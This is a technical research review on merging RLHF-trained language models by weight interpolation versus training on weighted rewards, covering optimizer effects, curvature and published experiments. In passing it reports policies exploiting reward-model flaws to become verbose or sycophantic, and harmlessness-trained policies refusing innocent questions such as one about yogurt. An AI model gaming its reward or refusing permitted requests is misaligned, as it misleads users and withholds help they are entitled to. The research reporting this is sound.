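Reinforcement learning may need Adam less than other training does. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with automatically checked rewards. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averaged 70.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for AdamW. They also found that the quantity by which Adam divides each step had a standard deviation across weights 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. If this quantity were the same for every weight, Adam would just rescale the gradient.

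That second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the divisors were also smaller overall and the distortion of the step depends on their variation relative to their typical size. The trained weights suggest that Adam's rescaling still matters, since AdamW and SGD reached similar scores with quite different updates. AdamW changed about 9% of Qwen3-8B's weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%. A developer who plans to merge models could avoid this problem by using SGD, but these experiments did not use learned reward models or merge any models.

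### Training data that each policy generates

The least-squares theorem assumes that every run fits its targets on the same inputs. In on-policy reinforcement learning, each policy learns from responses it has just generated, so a helpfulness run soon trains mostly on detailed answers, while a harmlessness run trains on more refusals.

This doesn't make the objective itself a moving target. The average reward of a policy with weights $\theta$ is a fixed function of $\theta$, even though estimating it requires new samples. What changes is the curvature around the peaks. By the KL identity, a policy $\pi$ falls $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_i)$ short of the optimal policy $\pi_i$ for reward $i$. If the network can represent $\pi_i$ with weights $\theta_i$, the shortfall near that peak is

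$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_i)^\top F_i\,(\theta-\theta_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the Fisher matrix of $\pi_i$. The KL penalty gave every reward the same curvature, $\beta F$, near the reference model. At the peaks, each reward has the curvature of its own policy instead.

In the earlier example of a full answer, a refusal and a careful answer, with linear logits and $\beta=0.5$, the Fisher matrices at the two peaks differ by a factor of up to 16. For quadratic rewards with equal stakes, interpolation could lose $0.19\Delta$ at a curvature ratio of 16. Yet interpolation is exact in this example, because averaging linear logits gives the optimal policy whatever the curvature at the peaks. Different on-policy data therefore removes one justification for interpolation, but it doesn't imply that interpolation fails.

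Mukherjee and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the training signal shifts. Each new gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the running average of earlier ones in supervised fine-tuning, but $-0.007$ in reinforcement learning. They attribute the near-zero similarity to the changing policy, although noise from sampling a limited number of responses could also cause it.

On-policy data also helps merging by keeping weight updates small. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the weight change after training on mathematics. It was 6.5 for supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, 2.36 for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected responses, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning.

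### Saturation and thresholds

Many rewards have a ceiling, and some are nearly pass/fail. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, notes that earlier datasets often defined safety by whether the model refused. A pass/fail score can make a quadratic approximation of the average reward very poor, even though the average doesn't jump, because response probabilities vary smoothly with the weights.

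Suppose refusing a harmful request earns one point, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference model refuses half the time. The optimal policy raises the log-odds of refusal from 0 to 10. If the log-odds is the model's only weight, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. It falls by a factor of about 5,500, from 0.25 at the reference model to 0.000045 at the optimal policy. A quadratic fitted at either point would be accurate on little of the path between them.

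Thresholds can also break linear mode connectivity. Suppose a helpful model has log-odds of refusal of $-6$ and a harmless one has 2, so they refuse 0.2% and 88% of the time. If the log-odds average exactly, the halfway model has log-odds of $-2$ and refuses 12% of the time, far below the 44% that the condition requires. Coverage is unaffected here, because interpolation still produces every refusal rate between the two endpoints. But the developer can no longer choose the coefficient easily, since most of the change in refusal rate happens over a narrow range of coefficients.

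In other cases, saturation makes a soup better than the quadratic theory predicts. Suppose the two rewards use separate prompts and each model has raised the log-odds of the right response from 0 to 10 on its own prompts. The 50:50 average has log-odds of 5 on both sets and answers correctly 99.3% of the time. It loses about 1% of the gain, whereas two quadratic rewards would each lose 25%.

Saturation also slows training. Policy-gradient methods multiply each response's gradient by its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. Ren and colleagues show that the average absolute advantage is at most the standard deviation of the scores. For a pass/fail reward, that limit is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as it converges, which would make the exact stopping point less important.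 But the limit becomes small only if the scores become nearly uniform, and a model stuck at 60% success still has a standard deviation of 0.49.

### Over-optimizing a proxy

All the theorems concern the rewards used in training, which in RLHF are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. *WARP* describes how policies that move far from their starting point can exploit flaws in the reward model and become verbose or sycophantic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) identifies two obstacles to preventing this: reward models pick up on features irrelevant to people's preferences, and it is hard to design a penalty that keeps training stable without restricting it too much.

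A soup can therefore lie on the front of the learned rewards but not on the front that users care about. The reverse is also possible, because averaging often shortens the weight change. Suppose the learned rewards are the two weights $x$ and $y$, and the true value of each is lower by half the squared distance from the starting point. The single-reward models are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and training on a weighted mix of the two rewards moves the weights the same distance.

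| Model | Learned score on each reward | True score on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weighted training, $(0.71,0.71)$ | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Training on a weighted sum of the rewards scores higher on the learned rewards, but averaging the fine-tuned weights scores higher on the true ones. Averaging may also reduce the exploitation of reward-model flaws that only one model has learned to exploit. If both models exploit the same flaw, such as a preference for long answers, there is no reason to expect averaging to remove that behaviour. Comparing fronts with the reward models used in training would miss both effects.

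### Penalties, reward scales and run lengths

Unequal penalties and reward scales mainly affect the calibration of the coefficients. The formulas for the KL-penalized optimum give the corrected coefficients, which are proportional to $\mu_i\beta_i$ for runs with different penalties. Run length has a similar effect. In directions where training is far from converged, the weight change is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the coefficients should be proportional to $\mu_i/t_i$. For runs of 100 and 200 steps with equal preferences, the coefficients are 2/3 and 1/3, and the interpolated model is approximately what 133 steps of training on the equally weighted rewards would produce.

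In directions that have already converged, the extra steps make no difference, and the correct coefficient is still 1/2. If a model has both converged and unconverged directions, no single coefficient is right for all of them, and unequal run lengths also affect matching and coverage.

Developers often pick the checkpoint with the best score, so they can easily end up with runs of unequal length by accident. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used checkpoints from iteration 5 for two specialized models and iteration 9 for the jointly trained one.

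With Adam and no KL penalty, doubling a reward hardly changes a single-reward run, because Adam divides the factor out. In weighted training, however, the larger reward dominates the combined gradient. Interpolating with $\lambda=\mu$ may therefore give a different compromise from weighted training with the same $\mu$, even if the runs are otherwise identical.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) handles differences in reward scale in image and video models by standardizing each reward before applying the preference weights. For each prompt, it subtracts the mean score of a group of samples and divides by the group's standard deviation. This stops a reward with a larger spread from dominating, but it also changes the trade-off from prompt to prompt. Suppose two rewards have equal standard deviations on one prompt, but on another the second reward's standard deviation is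 four times the first's. Equal weights after standardization correspond to weights of 50:50 in the original units on the first prompt and 80:20 on the second.

A soup of runs that each standardize their own reward has the same distortion. The soup is comparable to weighted training that standardizes each reward separately, as Golan and colleagues do. If the weighted run instead standardizes the sum of the raw rewards, its trade-off varies differently across prompts, and a single interpolation coefficient cannot correct the difference.

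Mixing training methods creates the largest mismatch. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that weight changes from supervised fine-tuning are about 30 times larger than those from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The supervised model therefore dominates a 50:50 average of the two models.

### Whether different rewards have similar curvature

The bound on the loss depends on the curvature ratio $M$, but no one seems to have published measurements of $M$ for language models trained on different rewards, or compared the models' Hessians or Fisher matrices. Ramé and colleagues' suggestion that more diverse rewards differ more in curvature therefore remains untested.

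The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on mathematics and the other on code. It uses the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients as a proxy for curvature. In one attention matrix, this proxy varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the weights of each model, but for almost every weight it differed by less than a factor of 5 between the two models. For two code models that differed only in their learning-rate schedules, the ratios between corresponding weights' values were close to 1.

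This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that $M$ is below 5. If curvature is proportional to the squared gradients themselves, as the Fisher approximation implies, a ratio of 5 between their square roots means a curvature ratio of 25. With equal stakes, the largest possible loss then rises from $0.11\Delta$ to $0.21\Delta$. The measurements also ignore interactions between weights, which caused all the loss in the example from *Hedging on the Frontier*. And because Adam averages over many past steps, its averages may include gradients from when the two models were still similar. However, $M$ would overstate the loss if the ratio were about the same everywhere or if the extreme ratios occurred only in unimportant weights.

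*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on helpfulness did better on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, which penalize answers that only seem helpful. This shows that the two objectives reward different things, but it doesn't show that their curvatures differ.

A developer could estimate the missing quantity with fairly little compute. Adam's saved averages from the two finished runs may already provide rough curvature estimates, and Li and colleagues used such averages in place of Fisher diagonals. For reinforcement learning, a safer method would be to sample responses from each single-reward model and average the squared gradients of their log-probabilities. This estimates the diagonal of $F_i$, and $\beta F_i$ is the curvature at the peak. The variance formula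 for diagonal Hessians would then give an estimated loss, which is more informative than $M$ alone. A low estimate would support interpolation if the rewards are roughly quadratic between the models. A high estimate would be harder to interpret, as the example with a ratio of 16 shows.

### How far apart the runs end up

The quadratic and linear approximations are both accurate only when the fine-tuned models stay close together. Ren and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the weights about an eighth as much as supervised fine-tuning did, so a second-order error would be about 70 times smaller if the networks were equally curved. But the possible gain from a good compromise also shrinks as the models get closer.

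The direction in which a model's weights move also matters. Ren and colleagues moved supervised and reinforcement-learning models towards their merged versions and, for comparison, the same distance in random directions. The random moves had little effect on either kind. Moving towards the merged version clearly hurt the supervised models but not the reinforcement-learning ones. In their pairwise averages, mathematics scores fell by 16% for supervised models and 3.9% for reinforcement-learning models, and instruction-following scores fell by 23% and 6.2%. Both kinds lost more than half their score on logic puzzles. The study merged models that had learned different tasks, and it compared the results with the unmerged models rather than with weighted training.

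Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparsity Curse*. They merged publicly released models and tested them on school mathematics problems. A merge of two supervised models scored higher than the originals' average, while a merge of two reinforcement-learning models scored lower. Reinforcement learning had changed relatively few weights, and the two models' changes were nearly perpendicular. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to these properties.

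Perpendicular updates can't be the whole explanation. McClendon trained two Qwen3-8B models with the same recipe, one on easier tasks and one on harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which models operate simulated apps. Their weight changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10, yet the merged models performed about as well as the jointly trained one. The recipe may explain why the outcomes differed, since Wu and colleagues' models came from separate projects that used different algorithms. A rewarded soup changes only the reward. McClendon's result is imprecise, though. The trained models solved only 12% to 16% of 168 tasks, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss, and the merged models scored below the unmerged ones on a measure that gave partial credit.

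Closeness may also decrease in longer runs. In checkpoints from PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that updates gradually spread to more weights while accuracy fluctuated. Ramé and colleagues' results from runs of doubled length are reassuring, but they cover only a few epochs. Neither study compares soups with weighted training over the much longer reinforcement-learning runs that developers now use for reasoning.

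### The premises and what fails without them

The table's last column gives the claim that could fail if RLHF breaks that row's premise while the other premises hold. Coverage and matching here are relative to weighted training under the same procedure.

| Premise | Status in RLHF | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Runs converge | Developers often stop early | None with equal curvature and plain gradient steps; matching and coverage if curvatures are only proportional |
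| Steps are linear in the gradient | Most developers use Adam | Matching and coverage if runs stop early; none if they reach a unique optimum |
| Runs share the same data | Each policy learns from its own responses | Possibly all three, but none with linear logits that can represent the optimal policies |
| Rewards are locally quadratic | Many rewards saturate or have thresholds | Often only calibration; the bound in $M$ no longer applies |
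| Learned rewards reflect what users want | Policies can exploit reward models | None for the learned rewards; all three may fail for what users want |
| Penalties, scales and run lengths are equal | They often differ unless developers control them | Calibration first; matching and coverage if the correction varies by prompt or direction |
| Rewards have similar curvature | Apparently unmeasured | Calibration if curvatures are proportional but unequal; otherwise all three |
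| Runs stay close together | Updates are small but may spread in long runs | Possibly all three, as the quadratic and linear approximations break down |

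## Experiments comparing interpolation with training on the weighted reward

RLHF breaks many of the assumptions behind exact interpolation, but only experiments can show how much reward is lost as a result. The natural test is to train single-reward models and weighted-reward models from the same starting weights, with the same algorithm and budget, then interpolate the single-reward models' weights and compare the results with the weighted-reward models. Most papers that do this summarize each front by its hypervolume.

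### The original experiments

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b for summarization with PPO and low-rank adapters, and they also trained models on several weighted mixes of the completeness and factuality rewards. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, interpolation scored 8% worse than weighted training (0.367 versus 0.340). On Reddit posts, it scored 1% better (1.176 versus 1.186). They give no error bars for these figures, so the 1% difference means little.

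The table gives their other main comparisons between two rewards.

| Task | Rewards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | BLEU1 and ROUGE | Equal hypervolumes (0.140) |
| Image captioning | BLEU4 and ROUGE | Soup clearly better |
| Image captioning | BLEU1 and METEOR | Weighted training better |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic quality | Soup better |
| Humanoid walking | Speed, and speed minus effort | Weighted training slightly better at equal preferences |

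For technical questions, film reviews and assistant dialogue, they trained only one model on a weighted reward, an equal mix, and the soup's front passed through that model's scores. These are easy tests because the reward models all scored answers on whether they were adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so the rewards probably conflicted little.

Ramé and colleagues conclude that interpolation does best relative to training on the weighted reward when the rewards are similar. In image captioning, BLEU4 and ROUGE largely improve together, whereas training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, results also got worse when they added a reward for avoiding not-safe-for-work content. This reward was inversely correlated with image quality.

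The image-generation result also shows that the model trained only for the first reward had not reached its optimum, since an average with 10% or 20% of its weight on the second model scored higher on that reward. Ramé and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, which could also explain why soups sometimes beat weighted training.

The experiment that doubled the length of training measured only the soups' fronts over time, not those from training on the weighted reward, so its good results do not show whether the gap between the two grew.

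The evidence that soups are useful in practice is stronger than the evidence that they are exactly optimal. In another experiment, Ramé and colleagues drew user preferences at random and gave each user the best of eleven weight averages, all made from two training runs. They compared this with giving each user the best of $M$ models, each trained on a weighted reward, and found that $M$ had to be much larger than two to match the averages. A slightly suboptimal soup can therefore serve users better than a few weighted models that leave large gaps between the preferences they cover.

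### What adding a mixed model revealed

In the captioning experiment with BLEU1 and ROUGE, adding a third model, trained on an equal mix of the two rewards, improved the soup's front. This is direct evidence that the two-model soup did not cover the Pareto front, because adding a model cannot improve a soup that already covers it.

Matching also failed. The original soup's front bulged outward, and any point beyond such a front has a higher weighted reward, for some preference $\mu$, than every model in the soup. For at least one user, a new model was therefore better than the best of the original averages. Calibration is a separate question, and setting $\lambda=\mu$ in the same experiment worked nearly as well as searching for the best coefficient.

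The original soup and weighted training had the same hypervolume here, 0.140. The third model improved the soup's front, so the weighted runs probably fell short of the true front too. Equal hypervolumes can mean that both methods miss the optimum by similar amounts.

### Tests on current language models

The most direct recent test comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. They used four language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and three tasks:

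- answering questions, with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness
- solving school mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and for following two instructions, such as a word limit
- rewriting comments, with rewards for keeping the wording and for hiding personal attributes such as the writer's age.

For each task, they trained five low-rank adapters with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight on the first reward. They used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each reward before weighting it. The soup interpolates between the 0% and 100% adapters in steps of 0.1. The soup and the weighted runs should therefore have the same end models and differ only in how they produce the intermediate models.

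The table gives the hypervolume of each front, here the area it dominates, so higher is better. The last column is the soup's gain over the starting model divided by the gain from weighted training.

| Task | Model | Starting model | Soup | Weighted training | Soup's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 99% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 103% |
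| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 93% |
| Mathematics | Olmo 3 7B | 0.117 | 0.414 | 0.450 | 89% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.490 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 100% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.466 | 0.685 | 0.675 | 105% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.479 | 0.796 | 0.830 | 90% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.342 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 106% |

The table leaves out two results because the soup and the weighted runs do not seem to have had the same end models. For Olmo on helpfulness and harmlessness, the soup's hypervolume was 0.624 and weighted training's was 0.463. But helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 points across the soup, while no two weighted models differed by more than 0.53 in helpfulness. For Qwen3.6-27B on rewriting, the soup's hypervolume was 0.360 and weighted training's was 0.422, and the scores for hiding attributes are similarly inconsistent.

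In six of the eight remaining comparisons, the two hypervolumes are within 2% of each other. Karouzos and Aletras report no error bars, but the end models, which both methods share, allow a rough estimate of the noise. For Olmo on mathematics, both sets of models changed steadily from one end to the other, so their ranges should be identical. The reported ranges instead differ by 0.007 for accuracy and 0.012 for instruction following. The small differences in the table could therefore be noise, but the soup's deficits on mathematics, 0.036 for Olmo and 0.034 for Qwen3.6-27B, are probably real.

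The comparison also slightly favours the soup, which is measured with eleven models, while training on the weighted reward is measured with five. Hypervolume counts only the area dominated by the tested models, so testing more points on the same front increases it. On a straight front from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, five evenly spaced models dominate an area of 0.375, while eleven dominate 0.45. For Qwen3.6-27B on mathematics, where the scores cover a wide range, this effect could give the soup an advantage of about 0.014, so its true deficit there may be closer to 0.05. In the other rows, the effect is probably smaller than 0.005.

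### When the coefficients need not sum to 1

Karouzos and Aletras also merged the same two adapters with each coefficient chosen independently from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On mathematics, this raised the hypervolume from 0.414 to 0.451 for Olmo, matching weighted training. For Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 0.796 to 0.823, closing about 78% of the gap to weighted training. Much of the soup's shortfall therefore seems to come from requiring the coefficients to sum to 1.

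The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are more surprising. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a single merged model dominated the other 24 in the grid. Its hypervolume exceeded that of the entire soup, so its coefficients cannot have summed to 1. For Qwen3-4B, its hypervolume was 0.765, compared with 0.737 for the soup and 0.739 for all five weighted models together.

A likely explanation is that the runs stopped early, after 500 updates at a low learning rate, and adding the two weight changes moved the model further in a useful direction. Another possibility is that the two rewards depend on different weights, so averaging dilutes both improvements. This is less likely, because weighted training doesn't have to average anything and should have found a model that keeps both improvements if it had run for long enough. The soup matched weighted training in these cases, but neither was close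 to the best achievable compromise.

Karouzos and Aletras's own method, LambdaMix, supports this explanation. It trains two adapters together. For each update, it picks a preference, generates responses from the corresponding mixture of the adapters, and weights the rewards by the same preference. The finished models have weights

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+c\,(\lambda_1B_1A_1+\lambda_2B_2A_2),$$

where $W_0$ are the frozen starting weights, $B_iA_i$ is the product of the factors in adapter $i$, and $c$ is a constant. They therefore lie on a straight segment in weight space, just like a soup of two models.

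This segment contained much better models than the weighted runs produced. For Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, compared with 0.741 for weighted training. At equal preferences it scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, while the weighted model scored 5.04 and 7.75. The ordinary soup was therefore limited in this case by its endpoints, which came from separate runs and had not been trained to work together, rather than by being confined to a straight segment.

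Training for different preferences does not explain all of LambdaMix's advantage. A version that kept the adapter mixture and the reward weights at 50:50 throughout training still reached 0.820, about 60% of the way from weighted training's score to LambdaMix's. Using two adapters instead of one may have given the model more capacity or made it learn faster.

### Comparison with one policy trained for all preferences

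Lee and colleagues compare soups with MAESTRO, a single policy that reads the user's preference from the prompt. It is trained with PPO on weighted rewards, with preferences drawn increasingly from the regions where the policy does worst. All the methods start from LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five seeds (higher is better) for BeaverTails questions and Reddit summaries. It also gives the correlation between the two rewards' rankings of the starting model's responses, where $-1$ means opposite rankings.

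| Rewards | Rank correlation | Soup | *Bone Soups* | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.66 | 8.79 | 9.48 | 10.59 |
| Humor and helpfulness | −0.43 | 5.54 | 6.98 | 8.87 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.19 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.48 |

The soup was 17% below MAESTRO on the first pair and 38% below on the other two. These gaps are much larger than the variation between seeds. Lee and colleagues also trained eleven separate weighted models, which took 102 GPU hours compared with 19 for the soup and 9 for MAESTRO. They describe MAESTRO as matching or exceeding these models, but they plot the models without reporting their hypervolume, so the table does not give the soup's exact gap to ordinary weighted training.

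Relative to MAESTRO, the soup did best on the pair of rewards that conflicted most, whereas Ramé and colleagues found the opposite. Dilution could explain this, because averaging loses the most reward when a single model could do well on both rewards. *Bone Soups*, which merges models trained on mixtures of the rewards, closed 38%, 43% and 99% of the gap to MAESTRO on the three pairs. This is also consistent with dilution, because its models have already learned to combine both objectives. But there are only three pairs, and the percentages depend on a reference point that Lee and colleagues set separately for each pair.

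*Bone Soups* also needs careful tuning. Lee and colleagues put 70% of the weight on one reward in each mixture. The front collapsed at some other settings, especially at the 60% that the original paper recommended.

The summarization result is hard to reconcile with the near-parity that Ramé and colleagues reported. Both teams used Reddit posts and the same kinds of reward model, one trained on human comparisons of summaries and one that detects unfaithful content. Lee and colleagues used a newer base model and allowed longer responses. They also set the KL coefficient to 0.2 instead of 0.05, and this stronger penalty should have made interpolation more accurate. Perhaps weighted training also did poorly in the newer experiment, and only MAESTRO found the better models.

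### Separating calibration from coverage

Recent papers usually set $\lambda=\mu$, so a score that depends on which user receives which model can be low either because the models are poor or because users are matched to the wrong ones. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues report an average preference-weighted score of 0.98 for the soup and 1.32 for MAESTRO. Some of this gap could come from the second problem, miscalibration.

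Hypervolume depends only on the set of scores, not on which user receives which model, so the soup's lower hypervolume suggests that it lacks good compromises. But if behaviour changes abruptly within a narrow range of coefficients, as it can with refusals, a grid in steps of 0.1 may miss the middle of the front.

Karouzos and Aletras report both kinds of measure. On mathematics with Qwen3.6-27B, the average preference-weighted score was 0.852 for the soup and 0.891 for the five weighted models. These averages are not directly comparable because the two extreme preferences, where scores are usually highest, make up 40% of the weighted models' average but only 18% of the soup's. A fair test would score both methods at the same preferences, once with $\lambda=\mu$ and once with the best $\lambda$ chosen on separate data.

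Most of these tests also use only two rewards. Ramé and colleagues averaged models trained on four assistant rewards and on five captioning metrics, with good results, but did not compare those averages with models trained on the weighted reward at a range of weightings. Karouzos and Aletras list more than two objectives as future work. The lack of such comparisons matters because the loss formula based on separate directions does not generally extend to three rewards.

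### What the reward models can hide

In nearly all these experiments, the reward models used in training also score the results. Lee and colleagues checked their findings by scoring the same responses with other reward models. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the policies trained mainly for harmlessness had learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals but the new one penalized them, so the half of every method's front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both rewards.

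MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new reward models, so its advantage does not seem to come from exploiting the original ones. But the original scores made some compromises look much better than they were. A soup that matches weighted training on such scores may only reproduce the same unwanted behaviour.

### A failure of linear mode connectivity

The clearest failure comes from *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which interpolated two policies for a simulated running robot. Two simulated teachers judged the robot's speed and energy use. One weighted speed at 60% and energy use at 40%, and the other did the reverse. The researchers learned a reward model from each teacher's judgements and trained a policy on each model with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Both policies started from the same network weights.

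| Coefficient on the second policy | First teacher's return | Second teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

At the midpoint, both teachers' returns were only about a third of their values at 0.2 and 0.8. The weights between the two policies produce behaviour that is poor by either teacher's standard. Conflict between the teachers can't explain the drop, since they rank the five policies in the same order.

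Adikari and colleagues don't report the returns of the two original policies or compare the interpolated policies directly with a weighted run, but they do report a combined score for their jointly trained policies, which puts two thirds of the weight on the worse-off teacher. The best compromise scored 4,886. Applying the same formula to the average returns in the table gives about 1,840 for the best interpolated policy. The comparison is rough, because 4,886 is the best score from several policies and test runs, but the gap is large.

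The failure probably occurred because the two policies shared initial weights but apparently no pre-training. Ramé and colleagues had more success with humanoid walking, where their procedure starts from a pre-trained model. The robot result therefore suggests that interpolation may fail for networks trained from scratch, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned language models.

### Comparison with the curvature bound

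The curvature bound of Ramé and colleagues can't explain the robot result, because it assumes quadratic rewards, which rule out a dip in reward between the models. It also can't explain why interpolation sometimes beats training on the weighted reward, because it compares interpolation with the exact optimum, which real training runs don't reach.

The language-model results are compatible with the bound but hardly test it. The bound allows soups either to nearly match training on the weighted reward or to do moderately worse, and none of these experiments measured the curvature ratio $M$. The captioning and image results suggest that soups get worse as rewards conflict more, while the results from Lee and colleagues suggest the reverse. Both could be right if the rewards' curvatures differ for reasons unrelated to how strongly the rewards conflict.

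A developer could test the theory with just three training runs, one for each reward and one for their equal mix. Suppose that swapping the single-reward models costs each reward the same amount $\Delta$, and that the weighted model beats the best average by $L\Delta$ at equal preferences. Rearranging the bound gives

$$M\ge\frac{1+2\sqrt L}{1-2\sqrt L}.$$

A loss of 5% of $\Delta$ would require a curvature ratio of at least 2.6, and a loss of 15% would require at least 7.9. A loss above 25% would be impossible for quadratic rewards. The same runs would test whether each midpoint score is three quarters of the way from the worse endpoint to the better one, as it must be for quadratic rewards. If it isn't, the quadratic approximation fails between the models, and the estimate of $M$ is not meaningful. If the weighted run fell short of the optimum, the measured loss would be too small, so even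 a measured loss of zero would not prove that the curvatures match.
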